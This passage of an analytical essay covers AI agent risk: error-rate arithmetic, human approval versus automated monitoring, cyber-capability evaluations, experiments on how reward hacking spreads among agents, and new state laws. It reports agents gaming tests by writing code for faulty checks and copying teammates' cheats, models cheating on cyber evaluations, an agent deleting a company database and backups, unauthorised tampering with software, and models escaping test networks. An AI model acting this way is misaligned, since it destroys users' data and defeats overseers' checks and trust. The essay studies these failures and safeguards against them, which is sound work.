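10,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 5,000 harmful actions.

Although each action is half as risky as before, there is five times as much harm because agents take ten times as many actions. To keep the total at 1,000, the checks would have to catch 98% of errors instead of 90%.

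Tenfold growth is plausible. Monthly downloads of the agent tools in Stein's census rose 175-fold in about a year. The number of actions may have grown much less, but error rates would have to fall a lot to offset even a fraction of that growth.

Rare events also add up as agents take more actions. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible, which is 8,000 in every million. Most of those are probably harmless, such as an email the user wanted to send. But if 1% of those 8,000 were mistakes and checks missed half of them, 40 actions in every million would do irreversible harm.

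The three parts of the formula also affect each other. Reviewers who rarely see an error may pay less attention. If the error rate halves but reviewers catch 80% of errors instead of 90%, the improvement disappears (0.005 × 0.20 = 0.01 × 0.10). New models also don't always behave better than earlier ones. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that others install more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

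The formula leaves out what would have happened without agents. People make mistakes too, so total harm could fall if agents take over work that people did worse. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police have recorded crashes for decades, but hardly any office keeps similar records of its employees' errors. Cheap agents also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and any harm from that work is additional.

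### From approving steps to stopping mistakes

If a reviewer needed ten seconds to approve each action, reviewing a million actions would take about 2,800 hours, while reviewing only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take about 22 hours. It therefore makes sense to save human approval for irreversible actions and to monitor the rest.

Experienced Claude Code users have already moved in this direction, approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because requiring it would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants them to ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its argument is good, given how readily users approve whatever the agent proposes.

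A requirement that operators be able to step in is harder to enforce than a requirement that they approve actions. An inspector can count approvals from a log, but to test whether an operator could step in, the inspector would have to stage a failure and see whether anyone noticed in time.

Agents sometimes act too quickly for a person to intervene. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would probably have been too late. Software has to block an action like that before it happens, or the agent must lack permission to attempt it.

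Claude Code's auto mode takes the first approach. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a separate classifier that checks whether each tool call is destructive, irreversible or unauthorised. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier is meant to block such an action without determining whether the agent was overeager, mistaken or pursuing a goal of its own.

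A classifier will miss some harmful actions, and if thousands of customers use the same one, it will tend to miss the same kinds for all of them. Safety staff who once designed approval prompts now have to find what the classifier misses, limit what each agent can access, and practice stopping one agent without stopping the others.

### Tests that last only months

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute warned that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

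It then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route in planted by its designers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

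Nobody was defending the network, a set-up error gave the models a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the result only weakly suggests that someone with the public version could break into a well-defended company. It is, however, strong evidence of how quickly a test can become too easy to compare new models. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and if the next model also succeeds every time, the institute won't be able to tell from this test whether it is better.

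Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a set of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. The tiers are only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

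Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the November rate and 5.9 times at the February rate. A security team that planned for 2026 using the November estimate would have prepared for about half the growth that the February estimate implied.

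Even a recent score depends on how the test was run. The institute has found that giving an agent more computing power changes how capable it appears, and that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A company can prepare for this by deciding in advance what it will do if its tests become inconclusive. OpenAI defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. When preliminary results for an upcoming Astra model could not rule that level out, the company expanded its safeguard testing before deployment. Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out is better than waiting for proof of it, but OpenAI still judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

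### When agents copy each other's cheating

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, and an agent's error rate can change a great deal once it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.)

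Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code tailored to them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed, or reported the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to return the wrong answer the test expected.

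Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' earlier code. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so a successful cheat was normally labelled "accepted". In some experiments Vaid planted a cheat in the file and changed only the label.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
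| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty file | 70% |
| An empty file on both problems | 32% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large to be explained by differences in set-up. The reviewer's result is more worrying for anyone who designs safeguards, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that works. The reviewer worked as intended, approving just one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still copied it.

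Agents also began cheating without an example. In teams that started with an empty file, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work carried a label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

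Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks pointed out the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12% instead of reaching 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the cheat was already accepted in the record.

About four fifths of the sessions used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The tasks were also unusual because cheating was the only way to pass. In most real jobs an agent can pass by doing the work, so 94% is a poor forecast for an ordinary software team.

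The experiments do show that an error rate measured on single agents can be badly wrong for groups. Suppose agents cheat 4% of the time when they see only honest work and 94% of the time when they see an accepted cheat, and that one agent in ten sees such a cheat. The overall rate is

(0.9 × 4%) + (0.1 × 94%) = 13%,

or about three times what a test without the cheat would suggest. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that evaluators let agents see each other's graded work. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading.

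### Is there time to adapt?

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about what to do, mostly because they disagree about where the danger will first appear and how much warning there will be.

#### Slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so businesses, courts and regulators get many chances to shape the outcome. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, over drastic restrictions, which they think would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

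A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give millions of people a new capability overnight, but people take much longer to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In medicine, liability, professional codes and device rules slow adoption further. Utah's first prescribing pilot is consistent with this, since physicians were still approving every renewal after seven months.

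The time that slow adoption allows for safety work helps only if people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Utah also approved new pilots before it had results from unsupervised renewals. Slow average adoption does little to slow attackers, who don't need a procurement committee's approval and can harm people who have never used an agent. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, but only if they adopt them.

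Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that people can keep control of AI without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Someone could accept that AI diffuses slowly and still reject this claim. The models that entered real companies' systems during tests got out through a misconfigured connection, which suggests that control is simple in principle but easy to get wrong.

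They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Narayanan (2026) repeated this caveat in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, but said he was not losing sleep over it.

#### Learning from gradual release

Developers argue that they can't learn everything about agents in the laboratory. Anthropic says an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests of the model alone can't predict it. Nobody could have discovered before release how experienced users would supervise an agent. On this view, releasing models in stages lets mistakes happen while the stakes are still low.

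This works only if developers notice failures quickly. Suppose a flaw harms ten people in its first month and use grows by 20% a month. If the developer fixes it after one month, it has harmed ten people. If the fix takes six months, it has harmed about 99, compared with 60 if use had stayed flat. Anthropic took at least six months to find one of its own intrusions, in records it could search freely. A developer may be much less likely to find a failure inside a customer's private systems.

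The developer also gains from an early release, while strangers may be harmed by the failures it learns from. It has limited time to apply those lessons before similar capabilities spread beyond its control. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer can't withdraw downloaded weights or monitor how people use them.

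#### Use inside the laboratories

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the most important deployment is inside AI companies, where the public sees it least. These companies use their newest models for their own research before releasing them to customers. If the models speed up that research, capability could jump before hospitals or banks have adapted to the previous generation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

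Usage records show that OpenAI's staff use Codex far more than its customers do, which supports the first step of the argument. It is less clear whether heavy use makes research much faster. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect is very recent or they are based on different measures.

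Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a disagreement between this camp and Narayanan and Kapoor over whether a company can develop very advanced AI without leaving the laboratory. Slow adoption will also slow research if models need long experience of real hospitals and factories to become good at that work, but not if coding and mathematics are enough. Work in both fields can be checked automatically, and progress has been extremely fast, which gives some support to the AI Futures Project's view. However, agents are still weak on Epoch AI's research tasks, which is evidence against it.

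#### Proof of safety first

Others want developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. Developers could do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy.

This position is most persuasive where a single failure would be severe and irreversible, because learning from experience is then a poor plan. It also makes the company that profits pay for gathering evidence.

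Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose agent is safe. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the behaviour behind its worst intrusion. A safety case goes out of date when customers add tools or the developer updates the model. Delay also harms people, such as patients who run out of medicine. A requirement to prove safety only for particular uses, such as prescribing, would be much easier to meet than one for agents in general.

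| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Slow diffusion leaves time to adapt | Banks, hospitals or utilities hand serious decisions to unsupervised agents within a year or two, or a few early adopters cause widespread harm |
| Gradual release teaches developers what they need | The same kind of failure returns after the developer says it has fixed it, or outsiders keep finding serious failures first |
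| Use inside laboratories matters most | Capability stays on its earlier trend even though AI does most of the research |
| Proof of safety should come first | Systems that pass strict reviews go on to fail about as often as those that skipped them |

Deciding between these positions would require figures that companies mostly don't publish, above all the number of serious failures per million actions and how long each took to find.

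### What the new laws require

Three American states have passed laws that will produce some of this information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. California also protects whistleblowers, and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

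A short reporting deadline helps only after someone has found the incident. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that takes six months to notice an intrusion can still report it on time. The law would be stronger if it also required developers to search their records for incidents.

Most known agent failures would also fall below the threshold. California's definition of a critical incident includes cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but otherwise it mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law sets catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, and the deletion of PocketOS's database comes nowhere near that. Regulators will therefore hear about the rarest events but get little of the data on ordinary failures that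 they would need to estimate an error rate.

Annual audits may be too infrequent for testing capabilities, since only eight months separated the first success on The Last Ones from the results on Zero Energy. They are better suited to checking things that change more slowly, such as whether a company follows its own framework and keeps usable logs.

All three laws target the companies that develop the most powerful models. New York's main duties, for example, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A car-rental software firm that gives a coding agent access to its live database has no duties under these laws, and neither does a bank that uses agents to draft credit memos. Yet those businesses decide what their agents can access, who monitors them and whether anyone keeps a backup. Other laws apply to them, including those on privacy, negligence and medical licensing,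 but none was written to collect evidence about agents.

The European Union's AI Act places more duties on businesses that use AI. It regulates agents by what they do, not as a separate category. Organisations that use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring, must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

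Many agents would fall outside the high-risk list anyway. An ordinary coding agent isn't on it. The credit scoring entry covers loans to people, so an agent that drafts memos on loans to companies would probably fall outside it too.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers security, identity and how agents work together. NIST's standards are voluntary, but customers and insurers can write them into contracts, which may be the quickest way to reach businesses that the state laws don't cover.
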